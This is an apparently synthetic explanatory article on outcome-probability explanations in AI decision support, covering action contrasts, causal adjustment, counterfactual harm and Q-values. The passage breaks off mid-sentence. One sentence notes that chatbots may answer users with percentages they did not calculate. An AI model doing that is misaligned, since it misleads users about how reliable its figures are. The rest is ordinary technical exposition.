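# Counterfactual outcome probabilities as explanations in AI decision support

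## What an outcome-probability explanation says

An outcome-probability explanation accounts for an AI system's advice or behaviour by stating how likely a result is. It refers to results in the world, such as arriving or surviving, rather than to the workings of the model. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, surveyed people with little or no knowledge of AI using a toy world. In it, a robot on a small square island has to reach a green square by moving north, south, east or west. In one scene the robot moves south from position (3,0), and the question is why it did not go east. The answer is that going east "has 0% probability of reaching the green position", while moving south has a 73.6% probability. In another scene the robot starts at (1,1) and goes east, and the question is why. The answer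 gives only a 65.6% probability of reaching the green position.

The 65.6% answer is a standalone explanation because it gives the probability for one action without mentioning alternatives. The answer about south and east is an action contrast, which compares the outcome probabilities of two or more actions from the same state. The two answers are about different squares, so 73.6% is not an improvement on 65.6%. The standalone answer also doesn't show whether east was a good choice at (1,1), because 65.6% could be the best or worst of the four moves.

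Cruz and colleagues also wrote a technical version of each answer, which participants rated lower on average. At (3,0), this version gives a Q-value of −0.998 for east and 0.181 for south. A Q-value is the total future reward an agent expects after taking an action, usually with later rewards counting for less. Its scale depends on the rewards the designer set, so −0.998 means little to anyone who does not know those rewards.

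The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward. A state is the situation at the moment of choice, here the robot's square, and an action is one of the moves available from there. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) gives the usual formal definition of a transition probability: the chance of landing in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. A transition probability covers one step, but an outcome, the result somebody cares about, may be many steps away. The outcome probability is the chance that a stated outcome follows from the current state, usually under a stated action. It also depends on the robot's later choices, so the 73.6% holds only if the moves after the first one south follow the same habits that produced the estimate.

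In a hospital the state is what the doctor knows about the patient, the action is a treatment, and the outcome might be survival at 30 days. Many clinical figures omit the action. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) gives two typical examples, the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease and the risk of early death in heart-surgery patients. Such figures still depend on an action, usually whatever care comparable patients received. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) states explicitly that the death rates in its worked example apply only while the AI's output leaves the usual care unchanged.

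### Three percentages that look alike

A percentage on a screen may be an outcome probability, a confidence score or an accuracy figure. "Moving south has a 73.6% chance of reaching the green square" states an outcome probability. "The most likely diagnosis is reflux (52%)" states a confidence score, the model's certainty in its own prediction. "This system has been right in about 76% of past cases" states an accuracy. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, sort what an AI system can offer a decision maker into predictions, information about a prediction, and information about the model. The three percentages fit these categories in that order, but a user who sees only "76%" can't tell which category it belongs to.

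Mixing them up can be dangerous, and the 52% shows how. It comes from a hypothetical emergency patient whom Humpherys and Jones describe. The patient has chest discomfort, and the model spreads its belief over five causes, each with its own risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days:

| Cause | Model's probability | 30-day risk given that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% |
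| Acute coronary syndrome (reduced blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives an outcome probability of about 5.6%. A doctor who assumes the top label, reflux, is correct and looks up its risk gets 0.1%, less than a fiftieth of the overall figure. Aortic dissection, the least likely cause on the list, accounts for 2 of the 5.6 percentage points. The rates are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones.

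A high confidence score would not have been enough to judge the risk either. In another of Humpherys and Jones's examples, the model gives two patients the same leading label with 70% confidence. It assigns the remaining 30% to a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and a condition with a 90% risk for the other, so their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%.

Confidence and outcome probability coincide when the label the model predicts is itself the outcome, as in a rain forecast. This common case probably explains much of the confusion between the two. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding. A forecast of "no rain" is of little use to them, because a 30% chance of rain may be enough to move the party indoors. Even in this case, confidence equals the chance of the outcome only if the model is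 calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it rains on only 70% of the days for which a model gave 90%, the score overstates the chance of rain.

Accuracy is an average over many cases, so it doesn't tell users how reliable an individual prediction is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives this as the reason for showing confidence scores. Accuracy also doesn't predict how often users will be right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that the AI had a historical accuracy of about 76%, and the participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. People do seem to react differently to accuracy and confidence scores. Nizri and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust, while its confidence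 scores hardly did. Neither experiment showed users the probability of an outcome under an action, so both provide only indirect evidence about outcome-probability explanations.

Designers often put several such quantities into one picture. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing a prediction beside its confidence or overlaying the two. It cites DITTO, a tool that plots predicted survival over time with a shaded area for the prediction's confidence. The shaded area shows uncertainty about the outcome probability itself. It is doubtful that users can keep these quantities apart. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an evaluation of a staff-planning tool in which some participants mistook the prediction interval for the forecast, and one asked what the difference was. An explanatory note did not resolve the confusion.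 That tool displayed forecasts over time rather than an action's chance of success, but the layout is much the same.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Cruz and colleagues call the answer about south and east counterfactual. Much of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, uses the word differently. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) explain the difference using an if–then statement whose "if" is untrue or has not happened. In causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, researchers fix the "if" in advance (the patient takes the drug, or does not) and ask about the "then". In explainable AI, researchers fix the "then" (the model approves the loan instead of refusing it) and search for an "if" that would produce it.

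*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the best-known example of a counterfactual explanation in explainable AI. A lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose income is £30,000, and the explanation describes how the applicant's circumstances would have to differ for the loan to be approved. This is an input contrast, which shows the user how the model's output would change if the facts of the case were different. An action contrast keeps the facts fixed and varies what somebody does. For the same applicant, it might read "a loan of £10,000 has an 80% chance of repayment, a loan of £5,000 has a 90% chance" (the figures are made up).

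The same ambiguity exists for robots and game-playing agents. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual methods in reinforcement learning generate a similar state in which the agent would act differently. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early method of this kind, which produces altered but realistic screens from Atari games. On the island, such an explanation would be "one square further west, the robot would have gone east", which includes no outcome or probability. Amitai and colleagues take the causal reading instead. Their method, COViz, forces a simulated car to take its second-best action, lets it drive on for a few steps under its normal policy, and shows the resulting path next to the one the car actually took. An action contrast makes the same comparison, but with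 probabilities instead of driving paths.

The two contrasts also differ in how anyone could check them. An input contrast is a claim about a model, and *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that one can test it directly by changing the inputs and observing the output. An action contrast is a claim about the world, where a doctor who operates on a patient cannot observe what would have happened without the operation. This is why causal inference mostly works with averages over groups. Simulation avoids the problem, since programmers can reset a simulated robot to the same square and try the other move. Shmueli and colleagues warn anyone who treats an input contrast as advice that it rests on correlations in the training data, so making the suggested change may flip the model's output without changing the real outcome. Evidence about how people respond to input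 contrasts is therefore only indirect evidence about how they respond to action contrasts.

### Where it fits among types of explanation

The Explanation Ontology is a machine-readable catalogue that sorts explanations by the user's question. It helps system designers decide what their systems need to be able to explain. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) listed nine types, and a second paper by Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, also called *Explanation Ontology*, expanded the list to fifteen. Four of them are relevant to the island robot. The sample questions below come from the ontology's *Catalog of Explanation Types*, with the drug question shortened.

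| Type | Sample question | Matching part of the robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | What percentage of people with this condition have recovered? | The figures 0% and 73.6% |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if this recommendation is followed? | What comes of moving south |
| Contrastive | Why drug A over drug B? | South instead of east |
| Counterfactual | What if input A was over 1000? | Only if the action counts as an input |

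For the last row, the catalogue defines a counterfactual explanation by different inputs that lead to a different recommendation, which is the input contrast again. The robot's answer offers no different recommendation, so on a strict reading it is contrastive. A designer who feeds the action into a simulator could argue that a changed action is a changed input, which would make the answer also counterfactual in a loose sense.

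On either reading, the answer combines several types of explanation, as Chari, Gruen and colleagues expected when they made the catalogue. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that people can run a simulation many times, so a simulation-based explanation may include statistical elements, and it argues for hybrid explanations generally. The catalogue lists accuracy separately, under "safety and performance".

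The labels affect which explanation a user gets. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses the ontology to pick an explanation type for a user's question and then generates the text. It supports five types, but not the statistical or simulation-based ones. For contrastive questions it runs SHAP, a method that scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Someone who asks it "why this and not that?" learns about features such as age or body-mass index, whereas the island robot would give the odds of each option.

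It is also unclear how often users want outcome probabilities. When the ontology's developers worked through a prototype for diabetes care with clinicians, more than half of the explanations needed were "everyday" or "contextual" ones, which draw on clinical experience and the patient's circumstances. The expert panel had only three specialists, so this is at most weak evidence.

### Trust and reliance

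Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is what the user does with the system's output, which shows in their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system at the right moments. Nizri and colleagues, for example, gave people rain and loan-repayment probabilities that they had adjusted in different ways. People's decisions tracked some versions of the probabilities more closely than others, but their reported trust barely differed.

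Reliance can go wrong in two directions:

| | User follows the system | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table doesn't show what the user would have decided alone. A user who had already settled on the wrong answer before seeing the system agree is counted as overreliant, even though the advice didn't sway them. Most of the experiments in the review therefore record one decision before the advice appears and another after it.

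It is harder to define when a probability is "right" than when a diagnosis is. A move with a 73.6% chance of success fails more than one time in four. If the robot goes south and never reaches the green square, south was still the correct advice, because east offered no chance of success. For an action contrast, the system is right when the action it rates as more likely to succeed really is more likely to succeed. An experimenter who scores the advice by the outcome of a single case will count some users who sensibly followed it as overreliant.

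### Who uses these explanations

Clinicians probably meet outcome probabilities most often, in the risk models described above, but judges meet them too. Lai and colleagues describe experiments by Green and Chen in which participants estimated how likely a defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. This is a standalone explanation because it gives a probability for one action, release, and none for any alternative. The survey also covers operators who monitor and direct unmanned vehicles. Their situation is closer to the island case, since they may have several routes to compare.

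The survey, whose literature ends in 2021, does not cover the newer group of people who ask a chatbot how likely an operation or a job application is to succeed. They define the state, the action and the outcome in their own words, often leaving one vague, and the chatbot may answer with a percentage it did not calculate.

Lai and colleagues found few studies with domain experts, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Much of the evidence about how a doctor or a judge would treat a probability therefore comes from laypeople.

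## Choosing which probability to report

"This patient has a 70% chance of survival" can mean at least four different things, depending on what we take as given. In the table, *s* is the patient's state, *A* is the treatment, *Y* = 1 means survival, and *Y*(*b*) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment *b*.

| Probability | In symbols | The user's question |
|---|---|---|
| State-only | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *s*) | How do patients like this one usually do? |
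| Observed-action | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *s*, *A* = *a*) | How did such patients do when their doctors chose treatment *a*? |
| Interventional | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *s*, *A* ← *a*) | How likely is this patient to survive if we give treatment *a*? |
| Strictly counterfactual | P(*Y*(*b*) = 1 ∣ *s*, *A* = *a*, *Y* = 0) | We gave *a* and the patient died. Would *b* have saved them? |

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, use the arrow for an intervention that sets the treatment from outside and the equals sign to pick out the patients who happened to receive it. The difference matters because doctors often choose treatments for reasons that bear on survival.

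A doctor making a decision needs the interventional probability, and both figures in an action contrast should be interventional. Clinical risk figures that name no action are state-only probabilities. The strictly counterfactual probability is for reviews after the event, such as when a relative asks whether an operation would have saved someone. The case for each choice rests on what the number means mathematically, which doesn't establish how users understand it.

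### One hospital, two opposite answers

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe (the figures are invented).

| | Treated | Survivors | Untreated | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The state-only probability of survival is 64%, since 640 of the 1,000 patients survived. The bottom row gives the observed-action probabilities, 58% with treatment and 70% without. An action contrast built from these two figures would count against treatment, even though the survival rate was higher with treatment among both mild cases (by 10 percentage points) and severe cases (by 20).

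Severity explains the reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe cases, which make up 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones. Severity is therefore a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and who survives.

To remove its influence, we ask what would happen if all 1,000 patients received the same care:

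- With treatment, 90% of the 500 mild cases (450) and 50% of the 500 severe cases (250) would survive. That is 700 survivors, or 70%.
- Without treatment, 80% of the mild cases (400) and 30% of the severe cases (150) would survive. That is 550 survivors, or 55%.

The group's interventional probability, P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *A* ← *a*), is the sum over severity levels *s* of P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *s*, *A* = *a*) × P(*s*). With this calculation, treatment comes out 15 points ahead instead of 12 behind.

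A doctor who knows that a patient's condition is severe should see 50% and 30%, not either pair of group figures. If nobody knows the severity, 70% and 55% are the right figures. Dawid and Senn point out that guessing the missing value doesn't help, because averaging over the possible values gives the group figures again.

The average effect also depends on which group it covers. Shmueli and colleagues list several standard averages, including the effect among everybody and the effect among those who received the treatment. Here the first is 15 points and the second is 18, because the treated patients were mostly severe cases, who gain more.

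### What the adjustment assumes

The calculation assumes there is no unmeasured confounder. Within each severity group, the treated and untreated patients must be alike in everything else that affects survival. Suppose doctors withheld the treatment from severe patients who seemed too frail for it, and nobody recorded frailty. Part of the gap between 50% and 30% would be due to frailty, but readers could not tell this from the table.

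The calculation also requires that doctors have tried every action in every group, a condition called positivity. If they had treated all 500 severe cases, there would be no data to support the 30%. A statistical model would still produce a number for that cell, but only by extrapolating from the mild cases.

Researchers can sometimes make the first assumption believable by collecting everything the decision maker saw. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triage Score* for Utah judges who set bail shortly after an arrest. The judges used only files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The assumption is harder to defend in a hospital, because a doctor at a bedside sees much that no record contains.

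A randomised trial meets both conditions by design, but its participants may be unlike the patient the system is assessing. Dawid and Senn give the example of TARGET, a trial of arthritis drugs made up of two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols. Even patients taking the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different results in the two sub-studies. Dawid and Senn conclude that it may be reasonable to carry over the sign of a treatment effect to a new patient, but not the exact probabilities. An explanation that gives probabilities of 70% and 55% therefore relies on stronger assumptions than a recommendation to treat.

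### Prediction under intervention

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call models that ignore the effect of treatment "treatment-naive". They describe an alternative, prediction under intervention, which estimates how a patient with given characteristics would do under a stated treatment strategy.

They warn that using a treatment-naive model to choose treatments assumes a steady relationship between risk and benefit. Their example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but ECMO may help a patient with an equally high risk who has already had one. The state-only figure for severe cases in the invented hospital, 46%, has the same weakness because it doesn't show that treatment helps.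 Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong or make it come true. For example, the 46% figure would rise to 50% if doctors began treating every severe case.

Balcarcel and colleagues name several ways to estimate interventional probabilities from records. G-computation starts with the outcomes:

1. Fit a model that predicts survival from severity and treatment. Here it consists of the four percentages in the table.
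2. Set every patient's treatment to "treated", whatever they really received, and predict their survival.
3. Average the predictions, which gives 70%. Repeating the steps with "untreated" gives 55%.

This is the adjustment from before. With dozens of patient characteristics, a regression or a neural network takes the place of the four percentages.

Inverse probability weighting starts with the treatment decisions instead. Only 20% of mild cases received the treatment, so each treated mild patient stands for five mild patients (1 ÷ 0.2). Among severe cases 80% received it, so each treated severe patient stands for 1.25. The 90 treated mild survivors then count as 450 and the 200 treated severe survivors as 250, which again makes 700 out of 1,000. For untreated patients, the weights are 1.25 for mild cases and 5 for severe ones, so the 320 mild survivors count as 400 and the 30 severe survivors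 as 150, which makes 550 out of 1,000.

The two methods agree exactly here because the example is simple. On real data they can disagree, since g-computation needs a good model of survival and weighting needs a good model of how doctors choose. Weighting also becomes unstable when an action is rare. If doctors had left only one severe patient in 500 untreated, that patient's outcome would be weighted to represent all 500. Imai and colleagues combine the two methods, which gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Balcarcel and colleagues also mention marginal structural models, which extend weighting to treatments that doctors adjust as the patient's condition changes.

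Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge that prediction under intervention needs detailed data, ideally from trials, and that the computation can be too heavy for a system that has to respond in real time. They accept that a model may not need causal inference if people use it only to estimate risk. That exception hardly applies to an outcome-probability explanation, which normally appears next to advice about what to do.

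### What a perfect trial cannot show

Suppose a large, flawless trial confirmed that 70% of patients survive with the treatment and 55% without it. The 15-point difference is the share of patients who would survive only with the treatment minus the share who would survive only without it, perhaps because of a side effect. The trial cannot show how large either share is, because each patient is observed either with the treatment or without it. The treatment may therefore save more than 15% of patients while causing the deaths of others. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) makes the general point that an ideal experiment identifies the average outcome under each treatment but usually not how the two outcomes combine within a person.

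The trial does set limits. The share who survive only without treatment cannot be negative, so at least 15% must survive only with it. Everyone in this second group dies without treatment, and only 45% of patients do that, so the share is at most 45%. Both extremes fit the trial perfectly:

| | Smallest possible benefit | Largest possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 55% | 25% |
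| Survive only with treatment | 15% | 45% |
| Survive only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| Die either way | 30% | 0% |

In the left-hand column the treatment kills nobody. In the right-hand column it kills almost a third of the people who take it.

Knowing the severity narrows the range. Among mild cases, survival is 90% with treatment and 80% without, so between 10% and 20% survive only with treatment. Among severe cases, the range is 20% to 50%, because treatment raises survival by 20 points and only 50% survive with it. The two groups are equal in size, so averaging their limits gives an overall range of 15% to 35%.

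Only the upper limit has moved. To reach 45%, the treatment would have to save all 450 patients who die without it, 100 mild and 350 severe. But only 250 severe patients survive with treatment, so it can save at most 350 patients in total. Further characteristics may narrow the range again, but Dawid and Senn show that it shrinks to a single number only if at least one treatment has a certain outcome within every group. They call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

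Strictly counterfactual probabilities have the same problem. Out of 100 severe patients, 70 die without treatment, and between 20 and 50 of those 70 would have survived with it. If a relative of a severe patient who died untreated asks how likely it is that treatment would have saved them, the most precise answer is therefore "somewhere between 29% and 71%", and a larger trial would not narrow this range.

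To give a single figure, software must assume how the two outcomes are related. If they are independent within each severity group, the answer to the relative's question is 50%, the same as the chance of survival for any severe patient who receives treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses a different assumption, the Gumbel-Max structural causal model, which specifies how the luck in the real course of events carries over to the imagined one. Its method, tested on data from cognitive behavioural therapy, looks for a series of decisions that differs from the actual series by at most a set number of changes and could have led to a better result. Another model could match the same data and still give different counterfactual answers, so a system that displays such a probability should state the assumption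 or show the range.

Choosing a treatment does not require this extra assumption. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* makes the same distinction for influence diagrams, which are charts of decisions, chance events and the links between them. Ordinary influence diagrams are adequate for making decisions under uncertainty but not for answering counterfactual questions.

### The chance of being the best option

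A system could also report the probability of achieving the best potential outcome, which Kawakami and Tian (2026) propose in *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making*. This is the share of people who would have a better outcome with a given action than with any alternative. They illustrate it with eight imaginary students who can each take one of three classes.

| Class | Average score if all eight took it | Students for whom it is the best class |
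|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 12.5% |
| B | 49.4 | 50% |
| C | 43.8 | 37.5% |

Class A has the highest average only because one student would score 100 there, but 5 in B and 0 in C. A school that wants the highest average should still choose A, but a student who wants the best chance of being in the right class should choose B. However, the new measure doesn't account for the size of the difference in scores, so it doesn't reflect the 95 points that one student would lose in B compared with A.

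The number is also hard to obtain. Kawakami and Tian can calculate it exactly only under rank invariance, the assumption that somebody in the top 10% under one action would be in the top 10% under every action. No experiment can test this assumption directly, because nobody observes the same person's results under different actions. The assumption fails in their own example, where the student who would come first in class A would come last in the other two. Without rank invariance, they can give only upper and lower limits.

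With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, their measure becomes the share of patients who would survive only with treatment, which is 15% to 35% in the invented hospital. Displaying treatment as "the best option for 15–35% of patients" could easily deter people from choosing it, although it raises survival from 55% to 70%. Between 45% and 85% of patients would have the same outcome either way, so the remaining patients are not all better off without treatment. Kawakami and Tian tested their estimation methods but not how people interpret the result, so this risk is a guess.

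### Should a decision depend on what would have happened otherwise?

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that treatment decisions should take these individual counterfactuals into account, and that doctors should aim to treat people for whom treatment makes the difference and avoid treating those who would do better without it. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" and use one of Mueller and Pearl's own examples to explain why.

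In a trial, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, where men choose for themselves, 70 out of 100 take the drug and 49 of them recover. The other 30 decline it and 21 of them recover. According to the trial, 49 would recover if all 100 took the drug, and the 70 who choose it account for all 49 recoveries. So none of the 30 who decline would recover with the drug. By the same reasoning, none of the 70 would recover without it. Combining the two sources therefore gives exact counts: the drug would help 49 of the 100 men and harm 21.

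A doctor might take "first, do no harm" to mean that a harm counts three times as much as a benefit. The weighted harm would then be 63 (three times 21), which is more than the benefit of 49, so this doctor would withhold the drug from everybody. The recovery rate would be 21% instead of 49%, which Dawid and Senn find hard to see as ethical.

They would rather ask each man whether he wants the drug. If only the men who want it were treated, 70 of the 100 would recover, and a doctor can calculate that number from interventional probabilities that take the preference into account. They also doubt that men in a trial and men in ordinary care are ever similar enough to combine their figures in this way.

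Part of the disagreement is about the word "harm". Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish counterfactual harm, where a patient does worse than they otherwise would have, from interventionist harm, where a treatment lowers the patient's expected outcome given what the doctor can know. Suppose a new drug has the same survival rate as an old one, but some patients would survive only on the old drug and equally many only on the new one. A doctor who prescribes the new drug meets the usual standard of care but, by the counterfactual definition, harms the patients who would have survived only on the old one.

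Other critics argue that counting counterfactual harm leads to absurd choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must fire either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun at themselves, each with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer. Suppose, though, that a life saved by choosing it counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the six-chamber gun. If the two guns' results are independent, the probability that the seven-chamber gun saves someone the six-chamber gun would have killed is 6/7 × 1/6, or 1/7. The probability of the reverse is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. Half of 1/7 is 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so under this rule the more dangerous gun is the better choice. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid on the meaning of causal counterfactuals, also treats the results as independent.

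Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to treat each potential outcome as random and compare the chances of survival. The safer gun is then the better choice, because its survival chance is 6/7 rather than 5/6.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a different problem when there are more than two options. They compare three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, using invented results:

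| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis with less resistance, 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always picks the option that is better for more patients would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. Ranking the options by their average outcome cannot produce such a cycle.

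Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the approach in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. A utility is a number for how good a result is, and a counterfactual utility also depends on what would have happened under the other options. The usual test of rational choice under risk is a set of axioms by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, one of which forbids circular preferences. Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy all of these axioms, provided the preferences are about complete sets of potential outcomes, not only the outcomes that occur.

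Koch and colleagues answer the roulette example by applying the same numbers to a bail hearing. With bail, 86% of people avoid a new arrest, compared with 83% with release. Bail prevents an arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues also find Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution ambiguous, because the same preferences can be written as two formulas that agree when outcomes are certain but recommend different guns when probabilities replace those outcomes.

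In response to the tuberculosis example, they argue that a doctor choosing among three treatments should use one utility covering all three instead of three separate comparisons. This removes the circular ranking, but the order of two options can then depend on the third. That would be awkward for an action contrast, because adding an option to the screen could reverse the order of the two already there.

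The proof shows that counterfactual utilities are consistent, but not that they are good. Dawid and Senn's main objection is that fewer people recover, and a consistent doctor could still withhold the drug from the 100 men. Koch and colleagues reply that the decision maker, not the statistician, should choose the utility. Gelman wrote about an earlier version of their paper in a 2026 blog post of the same title. He still did not see the appeal of such utilities, but he hoped the paper would help people who do.

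For many explanations, the dispute matters less than it may seem. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) notes that the expected value of a counterfactual utility usually cannot be calculated, because the data show only one outcome per person. The exceptions, according to the paper, are additive utilities, which value the outcome under each option separately and add up the results. When there are only two options, an additive utility always gives the same recommendation as some ordinary utility that includes a penalty for the action itself. Their recommendations can differ from those of every ordinary utility only when there are three or more options. A designer comparing two treatments can therefore report the two interventional probabilities and leave the weighing to the user.

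People seem to care about what would have happened. Koch and colleagues discuss an experiment in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When all the chances were a quarter as large, most preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility based on money alone fits both choices, but one that includes regret does. The experiment used gambles, so it is only indirect evidence about how users would react to an action contrast.

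Institutions may face a financial equivalent of regret. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, describe a clinic deciding whether its doctors should use AI to read cancer scans. On their invented scale, the AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. They then add a heavy penalty for each missed cancer that a doctor would have found without the AI. Reviews identify 80% of these cases, but only 1% of the cases in which a doctor found a cancer thanks to the AI. The value to the clinic of using the AI drops to 0.15, so the clinic would do better to give up a tool that improves diagnosis. Here, too, counting counterfactual harm leads to worse results for patients, as Dawid and Senn would expect.

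### The Triage Score

Imai and colleagues apply additive counterfactual utilities to bail decisions. They start from a weakness of ordinary risk scores, which predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. A judge who sees a high risk of rearrest after release can't tell from the score whether bail would reduce that risk.

Their data come from a randomised trial of 9,855 cases, in which some judges' files included the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. In cases without the score where the tool would have recommended release, 9.8% of the people judges released were rearrested, compared with 14.0% of those who had to post bail. These are observed-action probabilities, and they have the same flaw as the raw survival rates in the hospital example. Judges probably set bail for people they considered riskier, so the figures do not show that bail increases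 crime.

The Triage Score divides defendants into four groups:

| Group | After release | After bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

An ordinary risk score does not distinguish "preventable" cases from "hopeless" ones, although bail helps only in the preventable cases. The new framework also lets a judge treat bail as worse for a safe defendant, whom it burdens needlessly, than for a defendant whose rearrest it prevents. Because the utilities are additive, Imai and colleagues can compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone without knowing which group any defendant belongs to.

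That is a way of evaluating decisions, and the researchers say they have not built a Triage Score for any particular setting. By their definition, the score would give the probability that a defendant belongs to each of the four groups. Those probabilities are as uncertain as the share of patients who survive only with treatment, which could be anywhere from 20% to 50% for severe cases in the hospital example. A screen that showed a judge "preventable: 30%" would therefore rest on an assumption that no trial could check. Estimating the chance of rearrest after release and after bail does not require that assumption, and in a choice between two decisions, an additive utility depends on the outcomes only through these two probabilities.

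## Computing the probabilities from a learning agent

Unlike a hospital patient, a learning agent can face the same state thousands of times and try every action there, so outcome probabilities are easiest to calculate for robots and game-playing programs. The evidence is mostly direct, but there is little of it, and almost all of it comes from small simulated tasks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 works and lists only four that explain an action by the probability of reaching a certain kind of state. Two of the four come from the group behind the island robot.

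### Why a Q-value is not a probability

A reinforcement-learning agent follows a policy, a rule for picking an action in each state, and adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Most designers discount later rewards: with a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. In symbols, the Q-value for taking action *a* in state *s* and then keeping to policy *π* is the average (E) of the discounted total:

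*Q*^*π*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

The Q-value equals the probability of success in the special case where success earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor *γ* is 1. Each attempt's total reward is then either 1 or 0, so the average is the share of attempts that succeed. If 70% of attempts succeed, the Q-value is 0.7.

With other rewards, the Q-value no longer equals the probability of success. If failure earns a reward of −1, the same 70% chance gives a Q-value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Discounting can also give a less reliable action a higher Q-value than a more reliable one. Suppose one action always succeeds, but takes long enough that its reward of 1 is multiplied by 0.9 five times, giving 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Another succeeds 80% of the time and its reward is discounted only once, giving 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An agent that maximises discounted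 reward will choose the second action.

### Counting past successes

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) propose three ways to obtain a probability of success. Their main test uses a simulated robot on a floor of six rooms. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5 along one of two symmetrical paths. In each room it can go left, go right or stay, and each of the four middle rooms has an exit that takes the robot off the floor and ends the attempt. The reward is 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the floor, and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9. The researchers trained 20 agents for 300 episodes (attempts) each and averaged the results.

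The memory-based method counts. For each state and action,

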